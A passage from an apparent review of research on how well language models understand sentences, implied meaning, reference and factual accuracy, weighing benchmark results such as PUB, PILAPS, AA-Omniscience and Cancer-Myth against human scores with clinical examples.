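*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first tested 120 new participants on the same 40 comprehension items. Half saw each statement and its question on the same page. The other half read the statement first and could not go back to it when the question appeared. Those who could reread got 85.2% right, and those who could not got 73.0%. ChatGPT-4 scored between the two groups in the original experiment, with 83%.

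Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading closer to ordinary comprehension, since listeners cannot replay a conversation. That is reasonable for a theory of how people understand speech. But the 85% figure is the better comparison for deciding whether a person or a model should read a referral letter, because the person can reread it and the model also has the whole text available.

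Even 85% was below the roughly 90% that the original participants scored. The new team attributes the difference to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which it believes the original team counted. But the original paper states that its analyses excluded them. Even if they were counted, the checks made up only 5% of the trials. Answering all of them correctly would raise 85.2% to about 85.9%, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

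In December 2025, the team tested two newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Both got every item right. The items had been public for some time, so they could have been in the models' training data. The team wrote new versions of the seven sentences in a separate grammar test to avoid that problem, but it reused the original comprehension items. The perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear of how the models handle new sentences. Still, the models that failed in 2024 dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the newer scores leave little support for citing that result against current models.

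Llama 2, an older model, also seems to have learned more than its replies showed. When the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", the target answer was more probable on all 40 items, but only 66% of its actual replies had been right. As with the grammar verdicts, this is good evidence of what the model had learned, but it is little help to a person who received a wrong reply.

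Scoring was a serious problem. Rakshit and her colleagues had 350 people reassess the 840 replies that models had written without a length limit. They overturned an original score only if at least 80% of the raters agreed. By that standard, 191 replies originally marked wrong were right, and 54 originally marked right were wrong. Applying both corrections would raise the models' combined score on these replies by about 16 percentage points.

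Some of the overturned scores look like simple mistakes. When asked whether Andrew had been laughed at, Falcon correctly answered that Molly had laughed at him, but the original team marked it wrong. Others depended on the answer key. One model answered that the text did not give enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John, which was true, but the target answer was "no".

The raters confirmed only 32.7% of the original scores at the same 80% standard. On about 38% of the replies, they did not agree enough to decide either way. Judging a model's reply to a two-sentence puzzle was evidently harder than it sounds. The raters were paid volunteers scoring puzzles, not staff responsible for correcting a draft, so these figures do not show how often staff would catch a model's errors.

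Inference explains part of the difficulty. About 40% of the questions involved kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, a reader could naturally suppose that Alice may have kissed Mary. People made more errors on these questions, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two lowest-scoring models. Some of their wrong answers may have come from guessing what probably happened rather than from misreading the grammar.

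The Dentella group does not appear to have published a direct reply. In its 2025 grammar study, however, it had already responded briefly to the point about rereading, accepting that restricting people's memory could let models outperform them. That study came out two months after a preprint of the re-examination, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

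### Errors that newer models still make

Perfect scores on 40 items do not mean that newer models understand every construction. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on sentences with plausible and implausible meanings. The researchers wanted to study only constructions that the models reliably understood, so they dropped any with accuracy below 80%. Two constructions fell below that threshold for all seven models, both of them double-object constructions, as in "gave the girl a book". This result was a by-product of preparing the data, and the excluded items may have been unusually odd, but the sentences were short and the models were fairly recent.

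Members of the Dentella group have turned from grammar to inference. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5, on sentences with "if" in four languages. When people are told that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and that he has not mowed it, they tend to conclude that he did not get the money. That does not strictly follow, since he might have earned it some other way. The models were accurate on the literal logic but much less consistent than people in drawing the extra conclusion.

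Readers lose points here for not assuming that an unmown lawn means no payment, whereas in the kissing questions they lost points for assuming that Alice had kissed Mary back. Whether a model should take the words literally or infer more from them depends on the job. A lawyer checking a contract may want the literal reading, while a nurse answering a worried patient usually needs to work out what the patient left unsaid.

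## Tests of implied meaning, ambiguity and reference

A patient who writes "I don't want to bother anyone, but my chest still feels tight" is asking for help indirectly. To test whether models understand such hints, researchers write short scenes in which a speaker means something other than the literal words. The strongest models now do very well on scenes that gave models trouble in 2022. They do worse on some newer tests, though a few of those tests understate the models' ability.

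### How a hint becomes a test question

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of implied meaning in 1975. He proposed that people in conversation follow a few maxims, or rules: be truthful, be relevant, say as much as is needed but no more, and be clear, brief and orderly. Because listeners expect speakers to follow these rules, they can work out what a speaker implies but doesn't say.

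In their 2022 pragmatics study, Hu and colleagues quote a test item in which Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday. He replies, "I have to work." Esther can reason like this:

1. Juan has told me about his job, which does not literally answer my question.
2. I assume he is cooperating, so his reply must be relevant.
3. It is relevant if working on Friday would keep him from coming.
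4. He knows I can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop me.
5. So he means that he isn't coming.

Step 3 relies on knowledge of the world. If Juan tends bar where Esther is holding her party, the same words could mean that he will be there all night. Juan can also take the hint back without contradicting himself by adding "but I'll come by afterwards". Linguists call this *cancelling* an implicature.

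The simplest way to score a model on this item is to end the exchange with "which means yes" or "which means no" and see which ending the model finds more probable. Guessing would be right half the time. Hu and her co-authors used items with more choices, so that a wrong answer also shows what kind of mistake the model made. In one of them, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here." Jane breaks the maxim of relevance so openly that Leslie can tell she is doing it on purpose. The model has to choose the reason for Jane's reply:

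- She does not want to discuss the man (correct).
- She thinks the latte is the best in town (literal).
- The man makes unbelievable lattes (a link between words in the story).
- A coffee break is a bad time to discuss men (a non-literal reading, but the wrong one).

A model that chooses the literal answer has understood the sentence but not what the speaker implied. The researchers gave each model the scene and the numbered answers, and counted the number it rated most probable as its choice. They repeated every item with the answers in five different orders, since a model may favor the number 1. They acknowledge that people vary widely in how they use and understand such language, so "correct" here means the reading that the item's writers intended.

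### Results from 2022 and 2024

Besides broken maxims, the 2022 test covered white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, and whether two sentences belong together. The smallest models did no better than guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the strongest, scored close to people on some tasks but chose the intended punchline of a joke only 55% of the time. Jokes, irony and broken maxims, which all go against a listener's expectations, were the hardest for models overall.

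Hu and her co-authors then shuffled the words of each story and tested the best models again. The models still did reasonably well on every task except metaphor. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, but most readers would struggle to follow them. The models may therefore have answered some questions correctly by using the words in the story without closely following who said what to whom. Later models could be doing the same.

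Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *PUB*, with 28,000 questions in 14 tasks. They gave it to models from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and had three people answer 100 questions from each task. The most striking result came from questions about figurative language, such as what "The ex-slave tasted freedom shortly before she died" means. One version of the task included a hint explaining the right reading, and another included a hint explaining the wrong reading and why it did not fit. The models scored 20 to 25 points lower with the second kind of hint, while people's scores differed by only one point. Given the second kind of hint, Llama 2 answered that the ex-slave had died before she was free.

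That gap measures how easily a hint misled the models, not the difference between models and people. It could still matter in practice, because patients often include their own guess in their messages, such as "it's probably just a migraine", and a model that gives too much weight to the wording of a hint might go along with it. *PUB* did not include such messages.

The two studies also differ on difficulty concordance. Hu and her co-authors found that larger models tended to have trouble with the same items as people on four of the seven tasks. Sravanthi and colleagues found a task on which Llama 2 and people scored about the same but missed different questions. Llama 2 got some items wrong that a supervisor would probably not think to check. In one, a colleague asks "Have you made dinner plans yet?" and another replies "I have reservations at the new French place". The model classed the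 reply as a yes with conditions rather than a plain yes.

### What newer models score

*PragReST* reports scores from 2026 for several small models that anyone can download. On the stories from the 2022 test, Qwen3-14B got 81.7% right, compared with 86.4% for people. On yes-or-no hints like Juan's, it got 82.7% and people got 86.2%. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, did worse, with 68.1% on the stories and 74.3% on the hints, though the researchers ran it with little of its usual reasoning.

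Extra training brought Qwen3-14B to 85.8% on the stories and 86.5% on the hints. The standard error on the stories is nearly three points, so the scores show only that the model did about as well as people. The training halved the number of errors from taking words literally, but it did not reduce the number of conclusions that the story didn't support. In a clinic, a model that draws unsupported conclusions may be no safer than one that takes messages too literally.

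On the 2022 stories, a stronger model does not show the weaknesses that Hu and her co-authors reported. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, reused 165 of the stories and found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97.5%. It got every joke right, and about 97% of the irony items and 98% of the broken maxims. But the stories had been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training.

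Cao and her co-authors therefore added 60 English items with dialogue from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. They shortened the scenes and replaced the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue. Ten native speakers answered the same items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models and for those speakers.

| | Jokes | Irony | Broken maxims |
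|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 48 | 47 |
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 |

Gemini outscored the native speakers on all three kinds of item. In a matching set from a Chinese comedy, it outscored native speakers on two kinds and was one point behind on the third. The comparison group was only ten people from one university. The correct answer to each joke was the original punchline, and transcripts of the English show are online, so Gemini may have remembered some of the punchlines. But the researchers turned off or minimized the reasoning that some models normally do before answering, which may have lowered those models' scores.

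Every model did worse on the television dialogue than on the same kinds of items in the short stories. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 78% across the short-story tasks and about 41% on the English dialogue. A hospital that chose a model like Llama to run on its own computers would learn little from Gemini's score, or from Llama's score on short stories alone.

Literal readings of the dialogue made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. The difference was small for broken maxims in English (65% for models and 60% for people) and large for irony in Chinese (76% and 15%). A reply based on a literal reading still fits the words of the message, so a nurse would have to read the patient's message as well as the draft reply to notice the problem.

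Telling models to reason first does not reliably prevent misreadings. When Cao and colleagues asked models to think about the speaker's state of mind, literal readings made up a smaller share of the models' errors, but the share of other misreadings rose, though by less. Asking the models to think step by step slightly raised the share of literal readings. Gemini's overall accuracy fell slightly with either instruction.

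### Hints in recorded conversations

Test writers invent most of the hints they use, and these may be clearer than hints in ordinary conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds. In 144 two-line exchanges from earlier tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking recognized 81% of the hints and people recognized 91%. Of 50 hints from recorded telephone conversations, people recognized 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognized 60%. The other leading models in the comparison scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

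These are among the worst recent results for strong models, but the comparison with people is unfair. The models had to say whether the hinted statement was true or false, while people rated how likely it was on a seven-point scale. To adjust for individual rating habits, the researchers measured each rating against the person's own average, and they counted a hint as recognized if its adjusted ratings averaged above zero. Half of the items each person saw contained a remark that took the hint back, which lowered the person's average, so a middling rating could count as recognition.

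Some of the hints are also weak. In one telephone call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", and the model must judge the statement that the couple play golf near their home. They may well, but many people who live near a golf course never play. A model that answers "false" has arguably given a poor answer, since nothing rules the statement out, but it has avoided treating a guess as a fact. Similarly, if a patient mentioned living near a pharmacy, a careful assistant would not record that the patient had picked up the prescription.

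The models did much better on sentences where "some" implies "not all", and Gemma 3 27B got every one right. This is poor evidence that they understood the speaker, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 100% on these items when the researchers removed the sentence and the context. Presumably a statement such as "not all places do this" is likely to be true whatever the speaker said.

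The same study tested whether models notice when a speaker cancels a hint. Bo asks Aya whether they can help with anything, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This suggests that Bo should buy some. Then Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. A good listener drops the first conclusion, or at least checks with Cai before buying any. On the telephone hints, people both recognized the hint and lowered their rating after the cancellation in 72% of cases. The best model, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, did so in 40%.

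GPT-5.4 seemed especially unlikely to revise its interpretations. Its answer correctly stayed the same 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but its confidence moved in the right direction only 32% of the time after a remark that supported or cancelled the hint. If models behave like this in long chats, a patient who corrects an earlier message may still get advice based on the old one.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' measure of confidence probably exaggerates this problem. For OpenAI's models, they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If GPT-5.4 answered "false" all ten times before the cancellation, it could not answer "false" more often afterwards, so the test recorded a failure to update even though the model had nothing to correct. Similarly, a supporting remark could not raise the count for a model that had already answered "true" ten times. The 32% figure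 therefore includes both real failures to update and cases in which the count could not rise.

### One question with several meanings

"Have you done your homework?" can be a simple question. When a father says it sternly to a daughter who is playing a video game, he is ordering her to stop. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, she implies that she hasn't done hers. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests models on such cases by keeping a question's wording fixed, changing the situation, and asking them to choose among five meanings.

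On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 scored 62% and GPT-5 Nano 45%. The paper's introduction gives the best model score as 76%, for GPT-4o, but its results table lists GPT-4o at 62%. Asking the models to explain themselves before answering made little difference to most of them.

Part of the gap comes from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, which practically guaranteed a high human score. They then picked out the difficult items partly by looking for disagreement between people and models. The gap would very likely be smaller on a random sample of questions. Arai and Ren describe the models as performing well overall.

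The mistakes are still informative, because some come from reading too much into a remark rather than taking it too literally. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks someone to turn the volume down. The model focused on a detail of the scene and took this request as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

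A reviewer who has learned that models take things too literally would not look for errors like these. A model that sorts a company's customer messages by tone could misfile a polite inquiry as a complaint.

Every item in *DRInQ* has one correct answer, and the model has no way to ask what the speaker meant. Outside a test, asking is often the best response. Suppose a patient who takes two medicines writes, "Can I stop the tablets now?" If the message doesn't indicate which tablets the patient means, even a model that is skilled at reading hints can't work it out. A model that picks the likelier medicine may be right most of the time and would score well on a multiple-choice test, but a pharmacist would ask. Arai and Ren point out that asking also has a drawback, because people often hint to be polite, and a direct question can force them to say what they were trying to avoid. That is a good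 reason not to question a dinner guest who mentions the cold, but a weak reason to risk a patient stopping the wrong medicine.

The same limitation applies to Gemini's score of 97.5% on the 2022 stories. Choosing the intended meaning from a list is a different skill from noticing that a message has two meanings and that the difference matters. A multiple-choice score also cannot show whether a model would ask for the kind of facts that users left out in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

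### Working out what a word refers to

In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about packing to tell what "it" means. Pairs like this are called *Winograd schemas*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues published the idea as a test of common sense for machines, and the collection grew to 273 items.

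By 2019, language models were scoring over 90% on the test, and researchers had begun to doubt that it measured common sense. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the reasons. Some items can be answered through word associations. In a sentence about a knife that won't go through an apple because "it" is too blunt, a model could choose "the knife" because "blunt" and "knife" often occur together. When other researchers swapped the two candidates in items that allowed it, models' scores fell. Many items had also spread across the web, and RedPajama, a large collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the test's items. A high score could therefore reflect word associations or memory as easily as common sense.

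*WinoGrande*, a set of 44,000 items from 2019, was meant to fix this. It used an algorithm to filter out items with giveaways and kept the test answers private. People scored 94%, and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

Gevers and her co-authors reworded the public part of *WinoGrande* so that the word to be chosen came at the end of each sentence. All the models they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and Gemma 2 27B from 66% to 56%. The researchers checked whether the models had done better on the original sentences because they had memorized them, and found that memorization had little effect.

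Their scoring method may account for some of the drop. For the original sentences, they put each candidate in the blank and compared

P(rest of the sentence | beginning + candidate)

For the reworded sentences, nothing follows the candidate, so they compared

P(candidate | everything before it)

The second comparison favors whichever candidate is the more common word. If a sentence offered "bag" and "portmanteau", a model could prefer "bag" without working out anything about the sentence. Scores on this kind of test can also vary widely with the procedure. Google had reported 83.7% on *WinoGrande* for Gemma 2 27B, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66% before any rewording. The models they tested are old by now, so the study is better evidence of the test's weakness than of how today's chatbots handle pronouns.

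Reference can also depend on associations between things. A waiter who says "table six wants the bill" is talking about the customers. *PUB* included 1,100 questions of this kind, and Llama 2 did better on them overall than people, who did not recognize some of the names. But Llama 2 still missed easy questions. In "The chisel sculpted the masterpiece", it chose the blade as the meaning of "chisel" instead of the sculptor. In the *PragReST* experiments, Qwen3-14B scored 71.8% on these questions before the extra training and 80.3% after it, about the same as the 80% reported for people. *PUB* counted each model's best result across several ways of asking, so its scores for older models are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

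### Languages other than English

A model that understands implied meaning well in English may do worse in another language. *PILAPS* adapted its short stories for Chinese readers, changing names, idioms and jokes where a direct translation would have lost the intended meaning. Across all the tasks, models from English-speaking developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. Cao and her co-authors think the languages in the training data may explain this, but they tested only four models in each group and do not claim to have shown it. The weakness was not universal, since Gemini's average was less than one point lower in Chinese.

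*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote the items, mostly with some English mixed in and all in Latin letters, as people often type these languages on a phone. Several items test reference. For example, the Hindi word *kal* can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow". If someone says on Monday that her interview is *kal*, and a friend asks on Tuesday how it went, the interview was on Tuesday. Llama, Gemma and Command-A got the timing wrong. In another item, a speaker says on a Friday that an exam is "next week on Monday", which is three days away, but models put it seven days away. An appointment system that made this mistake would give people the wrong date.

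The models also misinterpreted refusals, invitations and expressions of concern. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try") is politely declining, but the models predicted that she intended to come. A Tamil mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands before they go is inviting them to stay and eat. Some models interpreted this as advice about hygiene, and none identified it as an invitation. When a Punjabi elder expressed concern by telling a younger relative that he looked thin, all five models interpreted the remark as mockery.

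Singh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so the examples do not show how often each kind occurs. The five models were all open and did not include the strongest commercial systems. One of them, Sarvam-105B, had specific training in Indian languages, but Gemma-4-31B did better at less than a third of the size. A model advertised for a particular language therefore still needs testing.

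Every model in every language did better at choosing a meaning from four options than at judging whether a single proposed meaning followed from the text, even though the second task has only three possible answers and so is easier to guess. Singh and her co-authors suggest that seeing the options helps models find the right reading. If so, multiple-choice scores in other languages, including English, may also overstate how well models work out a meaning without being given options.

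The researchers also had models translate the items into English and compared an automatic quality score with native speakers' ratings. The automatic score often failed to penalize translations that read well but had lost the speaker's point, especially with hints and with words like *kal*. A human reviewer who doesn't know the original language has the same problem. "Wash your hands before you go" is good English, and a reviewer couldn't tell from it that the guests had been asked to dinner.

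## Tests of factual accuracy and false assumptions

A patient can ask a clear question and still get a false answer. Researchers test for four faults that can cause this. A model may invent a fact, depart from the user's document, accept a false assumption in the question, or confuse what someone believes with what is true. These faults call for different remedies. A model that invents a drug dose needs a source, or needs to indicate that it lacks the answer, whereas a model that misreports a referral letter already has the source.

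### Inventing a fact

For one test question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly right, "I'm not certain" is an abstention, and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is an invented fact.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 hard questions of this kind to 36 models. The questions covered 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search engine, and the researchers told them to answer only if they were confident. Another model graded the replies, and the team calculated two main figures:

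index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (all questions − right)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstained every time would have scored 0 and come fourth.

The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right, and its index of 4.8 implies that it got about 31% wrong. GPT-5 was right slightly more often but wrong much more often, because it seldom abstained.

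Scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an index of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy and published the results as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

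The table shows the rounded percentage of all questions that each model got right or wrong. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the published scores. The last two rows use a changed set of questions, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
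| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 got more questions right than any other model, but it also got more than four times as many wrong as Google's Carbon. Excluding partial answers, about one in four of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. However, Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and a person would have to look those up. A clinic using review by exception could treat Carbon's abstentions as flags, but the 5% of questions it got wrong would still go through unflagged.

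Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Under the rule that Kalai and his co-authors proposed, a user who requires 90% confidence should deduct nine points. Fable's score would then fall to −130, while Carbon's would stay above zero. With no deduction, Fable would have the higher score.

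Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, use a different formula, called F1, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts:

F1 = 2 × right ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Fable and Carbon would both score about 0.72 on the *AA-Omniscience* questions if partial answers counted as unattempted. The same answers can therefore produce a tie or a clear winner, depending on the scoring formula.

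*SimpleQA Verified* is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from an earlier OpenAI test. The earlier test had some wrong answers in its key and included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A typical question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 2025 with an F1 score of 55.6 out of 100. Haas and colleagues also found that it can be hard to tell when a model is declining to answer. One model was asked how long a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. It replied that the show gives no exact number, but the answer key said seven years. The automatic grader was inconsistent about whether such a reply counted as an attempt.

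Both tests contain a disproportionate share of questions that leading models find difficult. Haas and colleagues, for example, removed questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, so a 22% error rate on the rest does not mean that 22% of a chatbot's everyday answers are false. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took Carbon's index of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. This is a fair comment on recall, but Carbon lost most of those points by abstaining, which does much less harm than misinforming someone. Few clinics could use Carbon at first, since Google released it to cybersecurity defenders before everyone else.

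### Departing from a source

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 adults under 50 over eight weeks, and a model summarizes the result as "The drug lowers blood pressure." That claim also covers older people and longer treatment, which the trial never studied, even though the summary contains no invented number or event. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell which limits were left out.

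Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts did, even when explicitly asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so a hospital that upgrades its model cannot assume that its summaries will improve.

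These rates are high, but they measure how often a summary widened a conclusion, not how often it would mislead someone. Omitting "in this sample" may not matter to a journalist looking for an overview, but omitting "in adults under 50" could matter a great deal to a doctor treating an 80-year-old. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The study is good evidence that a smooth summary can omit important limits, but weaker evidence of how often a late 2026 model does so.

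Google says that in its own tests Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, its predecessor, released two weeks earlier, according to Anews' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Argon's number is not stated, so the comparison doesn't show how many unsupported claims Carbon made. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. The two results do not contradict each other, because answering from memory is a different task from reporting evidence, but a buyer who looked at only one of them would be misled.

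Artificial Analysis now also checks for unsupported statements in a test of legal work that it developed with the legal AI company Harvey. The test has 120 tasks in 24 practice areas. Three judges compare each finished document with its sources, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule makes sense for a court filing, where one false statement can ruin otherwise good work, but it would be too strict for a rough list of ideas.

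### Accepting a false presupposition

A user tells a chatbot that her 70-year-old mother has lymphoma and that the mother's companions say it won't be treated because it is advanced. She asks what the family should expect. The chatbot replies sympathetically and describes palliative care and hospices. It doesn't mention that even advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable, or that a doctor, not the mother's companions, should decide whether to treat it. The advice might suit someone whose treatment really had ended, but it could lead this family to give up on a cure.

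In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three cancer doctors to rate answers to 25 questions from a cancer charity's website, without telling them who had written the answers. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, and the charity's licensed social workers averaged 3.20. The doctors liked the models' answers overall but noticed that the models often did not correct patients' misconceptions.

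The researchers then built a test of that weakness:

1. They collected 994 common myths about cancer treatment.
2. For each myth, a model wrote questions from imaginary patients who took something false for granted.
3. A model answered each question, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer corrected the mistake.
4. The researchers kept questions that the answering model had failed, and doctors checked a selection of them.

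In a test of 585 questions that each contained a false presupposition, GPT-5 fully corrected the presupposition in 42.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in only 5.8%.

The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed, so low scores for those models were almost guaranteed. They did not use the newer models to select questions, which makes those models' scores more informative. But the questions are still unusually hard, and the models would probably do better on patients' ordinary questions.

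Some questions require more than correcting a false assumption. In one, a person plans regular skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often he should have them. To get a full score, the model must point out that melanoma can develop in places a dermatologist does not usually examine, such as the eyes. This is useful to know, but the question hardly assumes otherwise, and a doctor who only recommended a schedule would have given a decent answer.

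Warning the model about false presuppositions helped on questions that contained them but lowered its accuracy on other questions. Zhu and colleagues used an automatic method to write a better warning, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41% to 88%. With this warning, Gemini's accuracy fell from 96% to 68% on 150 questions that models had flagged as containing a false presupposition but that doctors considered sound, and from 92% to 85% on a standard set of medical exam questions. These figures come from the results table. The abstract gives a somewhat smaller gain and more false alarms.

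If 100 of 1,000 patients' questions contained a false presupposition, the warning would, at these rates, increase the number of corrected misconceptions from 41 to 88 and the number of sound questions wrongly challenged from 36 to 288. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the 150 sound questions tested had already misled a model. Still, a nurse who reviewed every challenge would spend most of her time on patients who had made no mistake.

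There is little evidence about newer models. HLTH (2026) reports that in March 2026 Dr. Farag gave 13 models a case in which a patient developed a cough before first taking enalapril, a blood-pressure drug known to cause coughs. The drug therefore could not have caused the cough. Only Gemini was consistently correct. One case is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that several fairly recent ones could still overlook the order of events. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 4.7 has become better at telling users when they are mistaken, but CCStartup (2026), which reported the claim, could not verify it independently.

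### Confusing belief with truth

Suppose a patient writes, "I believe that antibiotics cure colds. Do I believe that antibiotics cure colds?" The correct answer is yes, even though antibiotics do not cure colds, because the patient asked only about the belief and has just stated it. A model that answers no has confused the belief with the medical fact.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether language models can distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. The final version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. GPT-4o recognized 98.2% of users' beliefs when the beliefs were true and 64.4% when they were false. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In the 2024 version, models answered correctly 80.7%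 of the time when the belief was someone else's and 54.4% of the time when it was the user's own.

The most recent models were over 90% reliable at judging whether a plain statement was true or false, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, so gaps in factual knowledge don't fully explain their errors. Knowledge may even have contributed to the problem, because a model must recognize a claim as false before it can wrongly correct it.

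In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found strong support for this explanation. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 1,000 statements, half of them false, using "I believe" and 17 other expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where the models did 14 points better on false claims. Accuracy would not vary so much if the models correctly processed what each sentence reported.

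In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked whether the claim was true without being asked. When they did this for a false claim, their final answer was right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% otherwise. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim tested for a causal effect by changing the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when the models were told not to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when they were required to.

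The models could therefore do much of the task once they identified it. Nguyen and Salim call the fault "task confusion". Qwen 3.5 dates from 2026, so the weakness persists in models newer than those in the original study. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

People rarely ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, but the distinction between belief and fact also matters when a model takes notes. If a patient says "I think I'm allergic to penicillin", the record should state that the patient thinks so. It should not present the allergy as fact or omit the remark because the allergy seems unlikely. The test results are a reason to check for such errors, but they don't show how often the errors occur, because the test contains no notes or records.

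Fixing this fault could make the *Cancer-Myth* results worse. The model should have challenged the false belief in the lymphoma example, but it should only report the belief in the antibiotics example. Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that an instruction against fact-checking could suppress legitimate corrections. A clinic that used one model both to take notes and to advise patients would need different instructions for each job, and a reviewer would need to check whether the model had corrected beliefs in the notes or failed to correct false ones in the advice.

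### Missing knowledge, misread language and search

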